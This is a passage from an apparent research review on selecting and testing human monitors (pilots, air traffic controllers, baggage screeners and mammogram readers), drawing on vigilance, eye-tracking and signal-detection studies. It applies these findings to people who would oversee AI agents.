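For the other two outcomes, the improvement could easily have been due to chance. Burgoyne and colleagues estimate that attention control accounted for 9.1 percent of the variance in setbacks that the AFQT did not explain, while the AFQT accounted for 5.2 percent that attention control did not. But in a sample this small, three tests with no predictive value would appear to explain about 5 percent.

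Restriction of range also favours the new tests in this comparison. The Navy had already selected these students partly on the AFQT, which directly narrowed the spread of their AFQT scores. Selection narrowed the spread of their attention scores only to the extent that those scores correlate with the AFQT. AFQT scores had a standard deviation of 11.6 among the students and 29.2 in a national sample of young people. Correcting for this raises the AFQT's correlation with setbacks from .26 to .56 (ignoring the sign) but that of visual arrays only from .30 to .47, which makes the AFQT look like the better predictor.

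However, the national sample includes many people who would never apply to become controllers. If the AFQT scores of realistic applicants had a standard deviation of 18, the corrected correlation would be .39. The true figure depends on who applies, and Burgoyne and colleagues had no data on applicants.

None of the attention tests significantly predicted the student pilots' results. Among flight officers, the sustained attention test correlated .34 with grades in a six-week introductory course. That is the study's most encouraging result for a vigilance-like test, but it comes from a small group in a classroom course. Adding the attention tests to the Navy's existing score did not significantly improve the prediction.

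### Watching an automated system

DLR's work comes much closer to a test for AI overseers. In workshops, experienced pilots and controllers told its researchers that future staff would need to monitor an automated system without acting, while staying ready to take over if it failed.

*How to Measure Monitoring Performance of Pilots and Air Traffic Controllers* (Hasse, Grasshoff and Bruder, 2012) divides good monitoring into four phases: getting an overview, anticipating what the system will do, noticing when it does so, and checking the result. Different parts of the display matter in each phase, so an eye tracker can show whether a person is looking in the right place at the right time.

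Eye tracking helps make up for the small number of signals in any realistic vigilance test. People move their eyes several times a second, so even a few minutes in which nothing goes wrong produce hundreds of observations.

Ninety applicants for pilot and controller training tried the simulation during their real selection, after DLR assured them that the results would not affect it. They watched an automated system direct traffic for five minutes, then directed it themselves for another five. Applicants who looked more at the relevant areas while watching tended to control the traffic better. The correlation was .21 for the whole watch, .30 for the moments when the system was acting, and .33 for time spent looking at relevant areas in the first 12 seconds, when the display was frozen. Even the strongest of these correlations explains only 11 percent of the variance in manual control.

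The automation worked perfectly throughout, so the experiment did not measure whether applicants would notice a failure. They also knew they would soon have to take over, which gave them a reason to concentrate that an overseer on a quiet shift lacks.

Existing tests may already capture part of this skill. Bruder and colleagues compared the same applicants' eye movements with their scores on DLR's ordinary tests. In the two scenarios of suitable difficulty, good monitoring correlated .25 to .54 with tests of attention and concentration. Correlations with memory tests were lower and not significant. The researchers concluded that monitoring should be tested separately, because the ability tests did not consistently predict how well applicants controlled the traffic. Contrary to their expectation, they did not find that people with more trusting attitudes to technology monitored less well.

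DLR's researchers then refined the approach. In *Eye-Tracking measurements and their link to a normative model of monitoring behaviour*, Hasse and Bruder (2015) tested applicants for controller training. They recommended assessing the overview and anticipation phases separately, because applicants concentrated most on the relevant areas during those phases. *On the development of a monitoring test for selection of aviation operators* (Grasshoff, Hasse and colleagues, 2015) describes work on a selection test for people who would have to detect system errors and take over.

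Later experiments included failures. *Eye movement indicators for successful failure detection* (Hasse and Bruder, 2017) found that people who caught a failure had looked at the display differently from those who missed it, and that the most informative measure depended on how close the failure was. Bruder and Hasse (2020) reported the largest of these experiments in *What the eyes reveal*, in which 101 people watched an automated system that failed at irregular intervals. Eye movements correctly predicted about 75.6 percent of detections. People who caught a failure had looked at the relevant information more often and more intensively, especially just before and during the failure.

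That is good evidence that eye movements show whether someone is monitoring properly at the time. But the success is partly due to the fact that people rarely detect a visual failure without looking at it. The 75.6 percent should also be compared with the accuracy of always guessing "detected", which would be 70 percent if participants caught 70 percent of failures.

An employer would still need to know whether people's viewing habits stay the same from month to month and throughout a long shift. DLR describes the successful use of eye tracking in selection and training as an aim. Eye tracking may be easier to use in training, because an instructor can show trainees where they failed to look without predicting anything about their careers. *Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* (Barzantny, 2024) examines eye tracking as a way to teach controllers to watch several displays and detect system failures.

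### Fighter pilots without sleep

An experiment with pilots of the F-117, a US stealth aircraft, suggests that people who pass strict selection can still differ in how well they cope with fatigue. In *Individual Susceptibility to Fatigue*, Van Dongen presents the results, which he and two colleagues published in 2006.

Ten Air Force pilots stayed awake overnight and flew a simulator at intervals from 11 p.m. until 7 p.m. the next day. In one manoeuvre, a left turn through two full circles, researchers measured how far each pilot strayed from the correct angle of bank. Some pilots got much worse than others. Van Dongen concluded that neither Air Force selection nor the pilots' choice of career had eliminated the differences in susceptibility to fatigue that laboratory studies had found in ordinary volunteers.

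Ten pilots are too few to show whether the differences were smaller than in the general population, and a steep turn requires continuous control rather than waiting for a rare signal. Still, the result is to be expected statistically, because selecting people on one characteristic barely narrows the spread of another unless the two are closely related. If flying ability correlated .20 with resistance to sleep loss, hiring the top 11 percent on ability would raise average resistance by about a third of a standard deviation but reduce the spread by less than 2 percent. An employer who wants staff to be equally resistant to fatigue would have to select for resistance directly, or arrange the work so that resistance matters less.

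### Checks and limits after hiring

Aviation relies heavily on the second approach. New airline pilots first fly passengers alongside an instructor, for 25 to 40 hours according to Broach and colleagues. After that, US regulations impose repeated checks and limits on everyone, however well they did in selection.

An airline captain's medical certificate lasts 12 months, or six months from the age of 40. The examination covers eyesight, hearing, the heart and mental health, among other things, but does not include a vigilance test. Regular renewal limits how long an illness can go undetected, but a valid certificate is little evidence that a pilot will be alert on a given day.

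Captains also have to pass regular proficiency checks, traditionally at least once a year and usually in a simulator. The pilot has to deal correctly with emergencies the examiner introduces, such as an engine failure. Pilots know something is about to go wrong, so these checks are better at testing how they respond to a failure than whether they would notice one unprompted. In a separate line check, an examiner watches the captain on an ordinary flight. The conditions are more realistic, but usually nothing fails, and the captain knows someone is watching.

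Broach and colleagues ask whether the tests for pilots' licences still measure the behaviour that safe flying requires, as flying comes to depend more on setting up and monitoring automated systems. They also note that flight checks commonly record only a satisfactory or unsatisfactory result, which is too crude to show a gradual decline.

Duty limits deal with fatigue without identifying which pilots are vulnerable to it. On US passenger airlines, a two-pilot crew may fly for at most eight or nine hours in a duty period, depending on when the period starts. Pilots must have ten hours of rest beforehand, including eight uninterrupted hours in which to sleep, and must declare themselves fit before flying. A pilot could still sleep badly during the rest period and declare themselves fit.

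Airliners carry at least two pilots, so one may catch a failure that the other misses. If each misses 10 percent of failures and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1 percent. In practice, they work the same night, read the same displays and often place the same trust in the automation, so their misses may be correlated. If the correlation is .30, both will miss 3.7 percent. Suppose instead that an airline used one pilot per flight but hired only the top fifth of applicants on a test that correlated .30 with detection. If detection rates had a standard deviation of 5 points, that pilot would still miss about 8 percent on average.

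## Testing airport baggage screeners before and during the job

Airports test baggage screeners when they apply, when they qualify and while they work. A screener looks at an X-ray image of each bag and either lets it through or sends it for a closer search. The job resembles that of an overseer who approves or refuses an AI agent's requests, because both must decide every case and nearly all cases are harmless. Baggage screening also provides a running count of how many threats each person catches, which pilot selection lacks.

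### A test for applicants

The X-Ray Object Recognition Test (ORT) measures how well people who have never worked with X-ray images can find a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. Its developers, then at the University of Zurich, described the design in *Aviation Security Screeners Visual Abilities & Visual Knowledge Measurement* (Schwaninger, Hardmeier and Hofer, 2005). The test uses only guns and open knives as threats because most people know their shapes. Test-takers also see the weapons before they start. The images are black and white because colour mainly shows what an object is made of, which would help only experienced screeners.

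A weapon is harder to find when it is seen from an unusual angle, when other objects lie over it, and when the rest of the bag is cluttered. The test includes eight guns and eight knives. Each appears in every combination of easy or difficult angle, little or much overlap, and simple or cluttered bag, which makes 128 images. The other 128 images show the same bags without a weapon. Each image stays on the screen for four seconds, about as long as a screener has at a busy checkpoint, and the test-taker then judges whether the bag is safe.

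Schwaninger (2004), in *Increasing Efficiency in Airport Security Screening*, found large differences in how well 284 applicants for screening jobs coped with all of the test's three difficulties. Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *The X-ray object recognition test (X-ray ORT)*, examined the test's reliability in 453 working screeners and 453 novices. Cronbach's alpha, which is roughly the average of all possible split-half reliabilities, ranged from .89 to .97 for screeners and from .91 to .97 for novices. These figures come from a single sitting, so they don't show whether a person's scores stay stable over months.

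The developers argue that the ORT measures a lasting ability because training changes the scores relatively little. Their evidence comes from 334 screeners who took it before and after two years of regular computer-based training. The screeners also took the Prohibited Items Test, which covers items from explosives to ivory but shows each one clearly for up to ten seconds, so it mainly tests whether people know what the items look like. Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger (2006), in *The role of recurrent CBT for increasing aviation security screeners' visual knowledge*, report that average sensitivity rose by 85 percent on the Prohibited Items Test but only 23 percent on the ORT. The paper does not report the correlation between screeners' first and second ORT scores, which is needed to show whether they kept their places in the ranking, since the ranking can change even when the average gain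 is small.

The best evidence that the ORT predicts job performance comes from 86 working screeners. Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger (2006) compared their ORT scores with how well they detected artificial threats in real bags over 17 months. The correlation was .41, so ORT scores accounted for 17 percent of the variance in detection. With 86 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie between .22 and .57. If .41 also held for applicants, an airport that hired the top-scoring fifth would raise average detection by almost 0.6 standard deviations. But these screeners were already doing the job, and experience may have improved both their test scores and their work.

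### Screeners hired with and without the test

Hardmeier and colleagues also compared 101 screeners hired with the help of the ORT with 453 hired without it. All of them took the Prohibited Items Test. Those hired with the ORT took it after about a year on the job and scored about 1.6 standard deviations higher than the others.

That gap is too large to come from the ORT alone. Scores on the two tests correlated .61, so selection on the ORT could produce a gap of 1.6 standard deviations only if the airport hired roughly the top 1 percent of applicants. The groups also differed in age and sex. Screeners hired with the ORT averaged 35 years old and were mostly men, while the others averaged 49 and were mostly women.

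Adjusting for age and experience reduced the share of variance associated with the hiring method from about 28 percent to 7 percent. Even the smaller figure is uncertain because the adjustment had to extrapolate. The screeners hired without the test had 2 to 26 years of experience, so none was as new to the job as the comparison group. The outcome was also a score on another computer test. Hardmeier and colleagues had begun comparing how well the two groups detected threats at work, which would be much better evidence.

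The developers have a commercial interest in the results. Schwaninger is affiliated with CASRA, a Zurich research centre that sells the ORT, training software and a certification test. CASRA (2019) advertises 20 percent better detection among screeners selected with the ORT, a figure that probably comes from this comparison. Zurich Airport, which began using the test in 2004, funded some of the research. *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* reports that many other European airports now use tests of this kind. Independent evidence that the ORT improves detection at the checkpoint is hard to find.

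### A short test of working officers

In *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment* (2018), Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe tested officers of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) with a different tool, adapted from the mobile game Airport Scanner. Officers searched 72 simulated X-ray images on a tablet and tapped any prohibited item they found. Those who did better were also faster and more accurate at the checkpoint.

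This supports the general idea that a short search test can predict detection at work, but the study is not independent of commercial interests either. Mitroff and Sharpe co-own a company that assesses aviation security performance, according to the disclosure on a 2017 conference poster of the same title. The officers in the study also already had the job, so an airport that wants to use the assessment for hiring would need to test applicants, hire some with low scores as well as high ones, and compare their detection rates later.

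Another experiment suggests that results from experienced officers may not carry over to applicants. Duke University (2013) describes a laboratory task in which 206 TSA staff and 93 students searched for a particular T-shaped figure. The officers were slower but more accurate. The time people spent searching before they gave up accounted for 59 percent of the variation in accuracy among the students and 37 percent among the least experienced officers.

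For the most experienced officers, the best predictor of high accuracy was spending about the same time searching each image. Fox News' *War Games* suggests this may be because these officers had developed a personal system for scanning an image.

This consistency resembles the steady reaction times that Unsworth treated as a trait, but it could equally be a habit officers acquire on the job. Officers who search erratically may also be more likely to leave. Whatever the explanation, applicants have not yet had the chance to develop a routine, so a hiring test that rewarded consistency would measure something that predicts accuracy only later in a career. Supervisors could make better use of a measure of consistency, for example by offering training to veterans whose search times have become irregular.

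Researchers have also tried broader sets of tests on TSA staff. In *Examining Predictors of Visual Search Success in Transportation Security Officers*, 375 officers completed a simulated search and answered questions about their personality, hobbies and spatial ability. RTI's *Basic and Applied Science to Improve Airport Security Screening* reports that spatial ability and conscientiousness affected accuracy.

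### Visual ability or vigilance

The ORT has little in common with a vigilance test. Half the images contain a weapon, so test-takers never go long without seeing one. They must answer after every image and can take a break after every 64. They know which weapons to look for and have a job at stake. A high score shows that someone can pick out a partly hidden gun while trying hard, but not whether they would still be looking properly after thousands of harmless bags.

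Baggage screening differs from a classic vigilance task. In *Determining the Optimal Time on X-Ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, Speed, Silva and colleagues (2019) point out that a searcher can recover from a momentary lapse by looking again. Good screening therefore depends less on attention at one exact moment than on continuing to search each bag thoroughly.

The experiment that gave sleep-deprived volunteers the three-minute PVT and simulated luggage showed that alertness still matters. The ORT also leaves most of the variance in detection at work unexplained. Some of that variance must reflect measurement error, and some reflects knowledge of prohibited items, since the Prohibited Items Test correlated .54 with detection at work. Differences in vigilance may account for part of the rest, but these studies can't show how much because none of them gave the same screeners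 a long vigilance task.

### Why rare threats are harder to catch

As in Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiment with discs, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Researchers call this the prevalence effect, and signal detection theory offers an explanation. Suppose a screener wants to make as few mistakes as possible and treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a fraction p of bags contain a threat, the best criterion is

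d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

measured in standard deviations above the average harmless bag. The rarer the threats, the more evidence the screener should demand. The table shows the results for a screener whose sensitivity stays at 2.5 throughout.

| Bags with a threat | Threats caught | Harmless bags stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 89% | 10.6% |
| 1 in 8 | 68% | 2.1% |
| 1 in 34 | 44% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Under 1% | Almost none |

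Real screeners do far better than the lower rows because they know that missing a bomb is much worse than searching a harmless bag. But the rarity of threats affects them too. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) reports an experiment in which 71 professional screeners inspected images for an hour on two occasions. Half the images contained a threat in one session, and one in eight did in the other. When threats were rarer, the screeners caught fewer of them, raised fewer false alarms and decided faster.

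Measured by standard d′, screeners became more sensitive when threats were rare. Buser thinks it implausible that people would search both faster and better just because there was less to find. More likely, bags with threats vary more in how suspicious they look than harmless bags do, whereas standard d′ assumes that both vary equally. With a measure that allows for unequal variation, sensitivity did not differ, but screeners used a stricter criterion when threats were rare. The argument is partly circular because Buser estimated the variation by comparing the same two sessions, but earlier studies of X-ray search found similar values.

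Buser's screeners knew in advance how common threats would be, but their criterion took time to shift, and their false-alarm rates kept changing until about 20 minutes into the session. Experiencing the actual rate seems to matter more than being told it, so a warning that threats are rare but serious may not be enough to keep people searching.

Some misses happen because people press the wrong key. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people in a laboratory search task correct their last answer, which eliminated most of the additional misses that occur when targets are rare. Participants had become so used to answering "no target" that they sometimes pressed the key before they had finished deciding. In 2009, Michael Van Wert and colleagues offered the same option in a simulated baggage task and found that people still missed many rare threats. An undo button is inexpensive and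 worth having, but it doesn't help when a screener sees nothing suspicious in the bag.

Threats that almost never appear may be even harder to spot. Players of the phone game Airport Scanner were very bad at finding the rarest items, which the researchers called the ultra-rare-item effect. Smithsonian Magazine notes that the researchers did not test professional screeners, who have more training and much more at stake than the players.

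### Artificial threats in real bags

Threat image projection (TIP) adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item to the image of a passenger's bag. It does this for between 1 and 4 percent of bags, depending on the airport. This measures detection during ordinary work and means screeners see threat images more often. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

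When a screener presses a button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it had added an artificial one. If it had, the artificial item disappears and the screener examines the bag again, because it might also contain a real threat. If it had not, staff search the bag. When a screener misses an artificial item, the system displays a message saying that they missed it.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these events, which involved 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Each screener's score was their hit rate for the artificial items. The table shows how many items a screener had to see before the scores reached a given reliability.

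| Reliability | Items needed in the first half-year | Items needed in the last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| .70 | 93 | 189 |
| .80 | 159 | 324 |
| .90 | 357 | 728 |

Screeners saw an average of 345 items per half-year. About three quarters of screeners saw enough items for a reliability of .80 in the first half-year, but fewer than a fifth did in the last. Buser and colleagues consider .80 the minimum when a low score has consequences for the screener.

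More items were needed because the average hit rate rose above 90 percent, which left less room for differences between screeners. The screeners may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the artificial items. The airport's two image libraries each held about 1,000 images, with four views of each item, so together they contained at most about 500 different items. A typical screener would therefore have seen each one more than once a year. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year, but Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest ones faster when scores approach 90 percent.

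TIP results accumulate too slowly to show whether a screener is fit to work on a given day. At about five bags a minute, a 20-minute session contains around 100 bags and three artificial items. A screener who normally catches 90 percent of these items would miss at least one in 27 percent of sessions. If fatigue reduced that screener's hit rate to 70 percent, they would still catch all three in 34 percent of sessions. The score becomes informative over months, but by then it averages good and bad days together.

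A hit rate alone also doesn't show whether a screener is better at spotting threats or just stops more bags. The airport could not calculate false-alarm rates, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of liquid. Some systems avoid this problem by showing prerecorded images of whole bags, which can include bags known to be harmless. This method suits hold baggage because its screeners often work away from the bags.

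In a 2022 study of another airport, cited by Buser and colleagues, screeners judged about a third of TIP images unrealistic. A screener could therefore score well partly by spotting flaws in the images. The feedback may also lead someone who meets threats only through TIP to assume that a suspicious bag is safe once the system shows that it added no artificial threat.

### Tests with real weapons

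Covert testers carry prohibited items through the checkpoint without warning the screeners. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners at the X-ray machine caught the item in 79 percent of 1,184 such tests. This is lower than their hit rate for the artificial items shown in threat image projection (TIP), so an airport should not assume that a screener with a TIP score of 90 percent would catch 90 percent of real threats.

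TIP scores predicted covert test results. With each standard deviation increase in a screener's TIP score, the odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50 percent higher. If an average screener catches 79 percent, a screener scoring one standard deviation higher would catch about 85 percent, and one scoring a standard deviation lower would catch about 72 percent. The difference between any two screeners is modest, but it is worthwhile across a workforce.

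How well the tester had hidden the item mattered much more. The odds of detection in the hardest tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest. Hindsight may explain part of this gap, because the airport's quality team reviewed each test's difficulty after learning the result. The researchers also averaged each screener's TIP scores over the six months before and after the covert test, so the analysis shows that the two measures agree but does not strictly show that one predicts the other.

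Earlier evidence was mixed. Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of .31 between TIP and covert-test results in one set of data and none in another. Like real failures in flight, covert tests are rare for any one person. The European screeners averaged two or three each over four years. An airport can use covert tests to estimate how well its checkpoint works, but it can learn little from them about an individual screener.

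Several US agencies have tested checkpoints covertly, and *Aviation Security* notes that their reports identify human error as the main cause of failure. It argues that rigid procedures leave too little room to develop officers' abilities. If so, that would be a reason to change the work as well as the selection of staff.

### Certificates and time limits

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) requires people who operate X-ray equipment to pass a standardised image interpretation test before they can work. They must then recertify at least every three years, with another image test and an evaluation of their job performance. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) amended the certification rules in May 2025, with at least six months' notice before the changes applied.

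One commercial test, QinetiQ's *National X-ray Competency Test*, asks screeners to recognise threats and everyday objects and to answer questions about the rules. Its makers update the images every year. Tests like this can show that a screener knows what a detonator looks like. Scores on the Prohibited Items Test correlated .54 with detection at work, which suggests that such knowledge matters. However, these tests do not measure whether screeners use that knowledge at the end of a shift.

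The TSA's records on each officer include annual recertification scores and practical skills evaluations, according to Kudrick, Caggiano and Speed (2015) in *Human Factors within the Transportation Security Administration*. They also report that even veteran, well-trained officers differ substantially in how well they read X-ray images.

Regulators try to keep screeners vigilant by limiting how long they review images without a break. The European Commission requires that screeners normally spend no more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images, followed by at least 10 minutes away from them. Screeners usually spend those minutes on another job at the checkpoint, such as searching bags. In the United States, 30-minute turns at the X-ray machine were standard in 2019, according to Speed and colleagues. Kudrick and colleagues point out a drawback of rotation, which is that if everyone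 takes a turn at every position, the officers who are worst at reading images will sometimes have to read them.

### How long screeners can keep looking

An airport security expert whom Buser consulted said the European limit probably derives from laboratory vigilance research, not from studies of baggage screening. Part of Buser's experiment with 71 screeners tested the limit directly by comparing a group that took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes with a group that worked for an hour without stopping. Sensitivity did not fall in either group, and the breaks did not affect it. However, the screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress, which might affect their performance if they worked that way every day.

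The experiment is weak evidence about rare threats, since even in its quieter session one in every eight bags contained a threat. In an earlier four-hour laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues, hits and false alarms both fell between the first hour and the fourth while sensitivity held steady, which again points to a stricter criterion. This shift still matters for safety, because screeners who are more reluctant to stop bags miss more threats.

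Field studies have found small drops in detection that depend on the pace of work. Meuter and Lacherez analysed TIP results from sessions of up to 30 minutes at an international airport. The hit rate fell by two percentage points over a session, but only when screeners examined more than 5.4 images a minute. This matches the laboratory finding that vigilance declines more when events come quickly.

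Buser then helped run a four-month trial at a European airport where screeners worked in a quiet room away from passengers. Twenty-two screeners could work for up to an hour at a time, while 19 others kept to the 20-minute limit. Hit rates again fell over time only when the pace was high. Screeners also became faster and rejected fewer bags as a session went on. Buser concluded that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes.

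Screeners in the trial's longer sessions could stop whenever they felt tired or distracted, which makes the results look better than a fixed hour would. The later minutes came disproportionately from people who still felt able to continue. Screeners differed markedly in how long they chose to work and in how well they did. Letting each screener stop early might therefore be safe where a compulsory hour would not be, provided that screeners notice their own decline. The sleep-loss experiments give reason to doubt that they reliably do.

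## How much radiologists differ from each other and from themselves

Radiologists who read screening mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breasts of women without symptoms, look for a rare signal much as baggage screeners do. In England, screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred. The readers have trained for years and hold licences, so the differences between them show how much variation remains after a demanding certificate. For each woman, a reader decides whether to recall her for further tests. Recalling a woman with cancer is a hit, and recalling a healthy woman is a false alarm. (Medical papers call the hit rate "sensitivity", which is not the same as d′.)

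### Differences between licensed readers

In *Variability in the interpretation of screening mammograms by US radiologists*, Beam, Layde and Sullivan (1996) gave the same 79 mammograms to 108 radiologists from 50 accredited centres. The highest and lowest hit rates were at least 40 percentage points apart. The share of healthy women for whom a radiologist recommended a biopsy varied by at least 45 points. Accreditation covered the technical quality of equipment and images but not the accuracy of the readings.

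Beam and colleagues also measured skill in a way that doesn't depend on the reader's criterion, as the probability that a reader finds the mammogram of a randomly chosen woman with cancer more suspicious than that of a randomly chosen woman without it. Guessing would score 50 percent and perfect reading 100 percent. Readers' scores differed by as much as 11 points. If one reader scored 85 percent and another 74, and both raised false alarms for 10 percent of healthy women, their hit rates would differ by about 22 points. Skill could account for roughly half of the 40-point spread, and the rest would come from differences in criterion and from luck.

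Other groups of readers vary about as much. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. Their hit rates ranged from 63 to 97 percent and their false-alarm rates from 15 to 66 percent. Those who did not routinely read screening mammograms caught as many cancers as the others but raised more false alarms.

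Results from ordinary practice are more realistic than test results but depend more on chance. The medical news site MDedge describes a study of 123 US radiologists and 35,895 diagnostic mammograms, which doctors order to investigate a possible problem. Hit rates ranged from 27 to 100 percent. The radiologists had read an average of fewer than 300 of these mammograms each, probably including about 15 from women with cancer, so chance must explain much of that range. But hit rates also varied widely among radiologists with similar false-alarm rates, and a difference in criterion cannot explain that variation.

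### Skill and criterion in ten readers

The best-known study of this variation is Elmore, Wells and colleagues (1994), *Variability in Radiologists' Interpretations of Mammograms*. Ten radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, 27 of whom were diagnosed with breast cancer within three years. A Yale thesis by one of the researchers, Howard (1994), *Variability of radiologists' mammographic interpretations and recommendations for management*, gives each radiologist's results. The table shows how often four of the radiologists called a mammogram suspicious for cancer, with the d′ and criterion these rates imply.

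| Reader | Women with cancer | Women without cancer | d′ | Criterion (standard deviations above the average healthy woman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 7% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| H | 56% | 7% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| B | 74% | 6% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| I | 44% | 1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |

Readers A and H had the same criterion, so the 29-point gap between their hit rates reflects skill. Readers B and I were equally skilled, but Reader I needed much more evidence before calling a mammogram suspicious and so missed more cancers. Across all ten readers, the criterion explains 55 to 80 percent of the variation in hit rates, depending on how one defines the criterion. These estimates are rough because there were only 27 cancers.

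The ranking also depends on which decision is scored. Reader J called the mammogram suspicious for only 37 percent of the women with cancer, the lowest hit rate in the group. But J recommended immediate further tests for 74 percent of the women with cancer and only 11 percent of the others. Reader A, the best by the first measure, recommended them for 93 percent of the women with cancer and 57 percent of the others. On this decision, J's d′ was 1.9 and A's was 1.3. J was evidently good at choosing which women needed further tests but reluctant to write down a diagnosis. A certifying body that scored the written diagnosis would have failed J, who was among the best at deciding whom to test further, the decision that matters most in screening.

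Kopans (1994), in *The Accuracy of Mammographic Interpretation*, objected that the study's design had amplified the disagreement. Radiologists at the Yale hospital that supplied the mammograms had called about 3 percent of that year's mammograms suspicious, but such cases made up 23 percent of the test. Ordinary practice includes far more mammograms that everyone would agree are normal.

Yet readers in ordinary practice also disagree more often about women who have cancer than about women who do not. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* found this by comparing the decisions of two independent readers for over 400,000 women in the English screening programme. Readers also agreed less when one or both of them had a high recall rate. Readers with high recall rates seem to recall different additional women, so they must differ in what they find suspicious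 as well as in criterion. If they differed only in criterion, two who both recalled many women would recall mostly the same ones.

### The same mammograms five months later

The ten radiologists in the Yale study read the same mammograms again after five months. Seven did not realise that they had seen them before, and only one reported recognising more than 3 percent. Howard measured agreement with kappa, which allows for the agreement expected by chance:

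kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The figures below are medians, and those for diagnosis give partial credit for choosing a neighbouring category. The comparison of each radiologist with their own earlier readings covers 50 of the patients.

| Decision | Agreement between two radiologists | Agreement of a radiologist with themselves |
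|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 78% (kappa .47) | 84% (kappa .57) |
| Whether to recommend a biopsy | 85% (kappa .49) | 91% (kappa .71) |

Two radiologists disagreed about whether to biopsy 15 percent of patients, and a single radiologist reading the same images twice changed their mind about 9 percent. More than half of the disagreement between radiologists is therefore what we would expect from one reader's inconsistency, and replacing a reader with a better one would not remove that part.

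Although their decisions on individual patients changed, the readers largely kept their places in the ranking. The ten readers' hit rates in the two sessions correlated .87, or .78 without reader J, who had the lowest hit rate both times. With ten readers, a correlation of .87 is compatible with a true value anywhere from .52 to .97. The rates at which readers correctly cleared healthy women correlated .81. Repeating the same mammograms makes the readers look more consistent than they would on a fresh set, because someone who finds a particular kind of cancer hard to see will miss the same cases again.

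At a later conference, the radiologists reviewed six of the mammograms they had disagreed on most. They traced the disagreements mainly to differences in what they saw, how they described abnormalities and how much these worried them. None of these differences is a failure to stay alert. Accuracy at reading mammograms therefore seems fairly stable for each reader, but the evidence concerns expertise and judgement much more than vigilance.

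### The reversed-order trial

Researchers have to follow readers through a working session to find out whether vigilance matters too. The largest experiment took place in the English screening programme, where two readers judge each woman's mammograms separately. According to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, a third reader or a group settles disagreements, and some centres also review cases that both readers want to recall.

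Two readers each work through mammograms in batches of about 35 women, normally in the same order. If vigilance falls during a batch, both readers will be least vigilant for the women at the end. If the second reader started from the other end, at least one reader would be fresh for every woman. The trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, describes the work as skilled and pressured but repetitive and "frequently intellectually unchallenging", which makes it a plausible place to find a vigilance decrement.

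*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports results for 1,194,147 women and 360 readers at 46 centres. Software randomly assigned each batch to one of four arrangements just before a reader opened it. In two, the readers worked in opposite directions. In the other two, both worked forwards or both backwards, so that a reader going backwards could not tell which group the batch was in. Earlier records from eight centres had suggested that readers working in opposite orders might find one more cancer per 2,000 women, and the researchers made the trial large enough to detect a gain of that size.

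| Outcome | Opposite orders | Same order | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Women on whom the readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

Reversing the order made no detectable difference. The confidence interval for detected cancers excludes the 0.05-point gain the researchers had hoped for. They also found no effect when they looked separately at younger women (whose denser breasts are harder to read), the first and last five cases in each batch, and the first batch of the day.

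Readers did not follow the allocated arrangement for 13 percent of the women in the opposite-order group. At 30 of the 46 centres, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which might have hidden a benefit. But the result was the same at the 16 centres where the second reader could not see it.

The remedy tested in the trial might have failed even if readers' performance did decline over a batch, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also checked whether the first reader did worse by the 40th woman than at the start. The odds of detecting a cancer barely changed (odds ratio 0.987, confidence interval 0.929 to 1.048). The share of women the reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4 percent to 4.6 percent, so readers raised fewer false alarms.

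Fewer false alarms suggest a stricter criterion, which should also reduce hits. If a reader starts with a hit rate of 80 percent, the standard signal detection model predicts that this fall in recalls would lower it to about 74 percent, or 7 percent fewer cancers. That drop is at the very edge of the confidence interval. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the readers already recalled women with minimal signs of cancer, so becoming stricter mainly reduced recalls of healthy women. The effect of a criterion shift depends on where the reader starts, and these readers may have started at a point where becoming stricter led them to miss almost no additional cancers.

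### What the trial means for laboratory findings

A short session is unlikely to explain the result. A batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes, and most of the decline in a typical laboratory task occurs within that time. But the work also differs from those tasks. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has decided, so a momentary lapse need not cause a miss. Readers set their own pace and choose when to rest. They are also experts who know that a miss could lead to a woman's death.

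The first difference matches Broadbent's 1971 conclusion that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. The result therefore limits how far laboratory findings apply but does not refute them. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention psychologist Peter Hancock's more radical view that the vigilance decrement comes from the conditions researchers create to measure it. The trial can't settle whether he is right, because it did not vary those conditions.

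### Longer sessions

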